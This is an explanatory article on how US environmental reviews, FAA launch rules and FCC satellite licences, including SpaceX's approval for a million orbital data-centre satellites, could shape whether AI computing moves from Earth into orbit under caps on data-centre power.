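The US government is trying to loosen these limits. According to Forethought, two executive orders in August and December 2025 told agencies to speed up or drop environmental reviews for launches. Pawlyk (2026) reports in *FAA seeks to ease environmental reviews for commercial space launches* that the FAA proposed a rule to do so in July 2026. The rule would let officials waive requirements from 13 federal laws, including the Clean Air Act and the Endangered Species Act. Johnson (2026) objects in *The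 Launch Rate Is Going Up. Our Oversight Should Too* that people learn what launches do to the environment through these reviews. She notes that the FAA's projections of future launches range from 500 to 10,000 a year.

Satellites need a separate licence from the communications regulator, the FCC. Its approval of SpaceX's million satellites requires the company to launch one by November 2033, 10% of the fleet by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). At 175 kilowatts per satellite, 10% of the fleet would total 17.5 gigawatts. That would be about 9% of AI's power use on Earth in 2035 if that use had grown by 20% a year since 2025, but less than 0.1% if it had doubled every year.

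The FCC treated effects on the environment and astronomy as outside its jurisdiction, so its licence limits radio interference and gives SpaceX a deadline for using its frequencies, but doesn't limit the total effect on the atmosphere or the night sky. At least four other American companies with similar plans still need approval.

### Limits on the ground and limits on launches

Restricting data centres on Earth makes orbit more attractive. Forethought estimates that at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, a gigawatt of computing costs $10.6 billion more over five years in orbit than at a site with grid power. If a cap on Earth let companies trade permits for data-centre power, launching the computers would be cheaper once a five-year permit for a gigawatt cost more than $10.6 billion. This would be true even before Starship reached the lower launch prices that orbit needs to compete without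 a cap.

A strict launch limit would stop companies from moving most of their computers to space, however much they were willing to pay. Those computers would have to stay on Earth, probably in whichever state or country still allowed them. Governments that want the growth to move off Earth would therefore have to let launches increase as they tightened limits on the ground. They would also have to count the energy used on Earth to make rocket fuel and run satellite factories, or they would miss some of the demand.

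Moving computers to orbit could also weaken government control. Forethought warns that companies might exploit uncertainty over which country's rules apply there. But SpaceX is the only company close to launching them cheaply in large numbers, and it needs American licences, so the US government could make complying with a cap a condition of launch. That would give one company and one government a great deal of power, which other countries might not accept.

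Launches could also face political opposition. Forethought thinks the present limit will probably not stop orbital computing, but says launches would have to increase about a hundredfold to compete with construction on Earth. That increase could provoke the same local opposition that data centres now face, and a new administration might review SpaceX's requests more strictly. SpaceX will be able to launch so little computing over the next few years that a gigawatt data centre banned in one state will usually be built in another state rather than in orbit.
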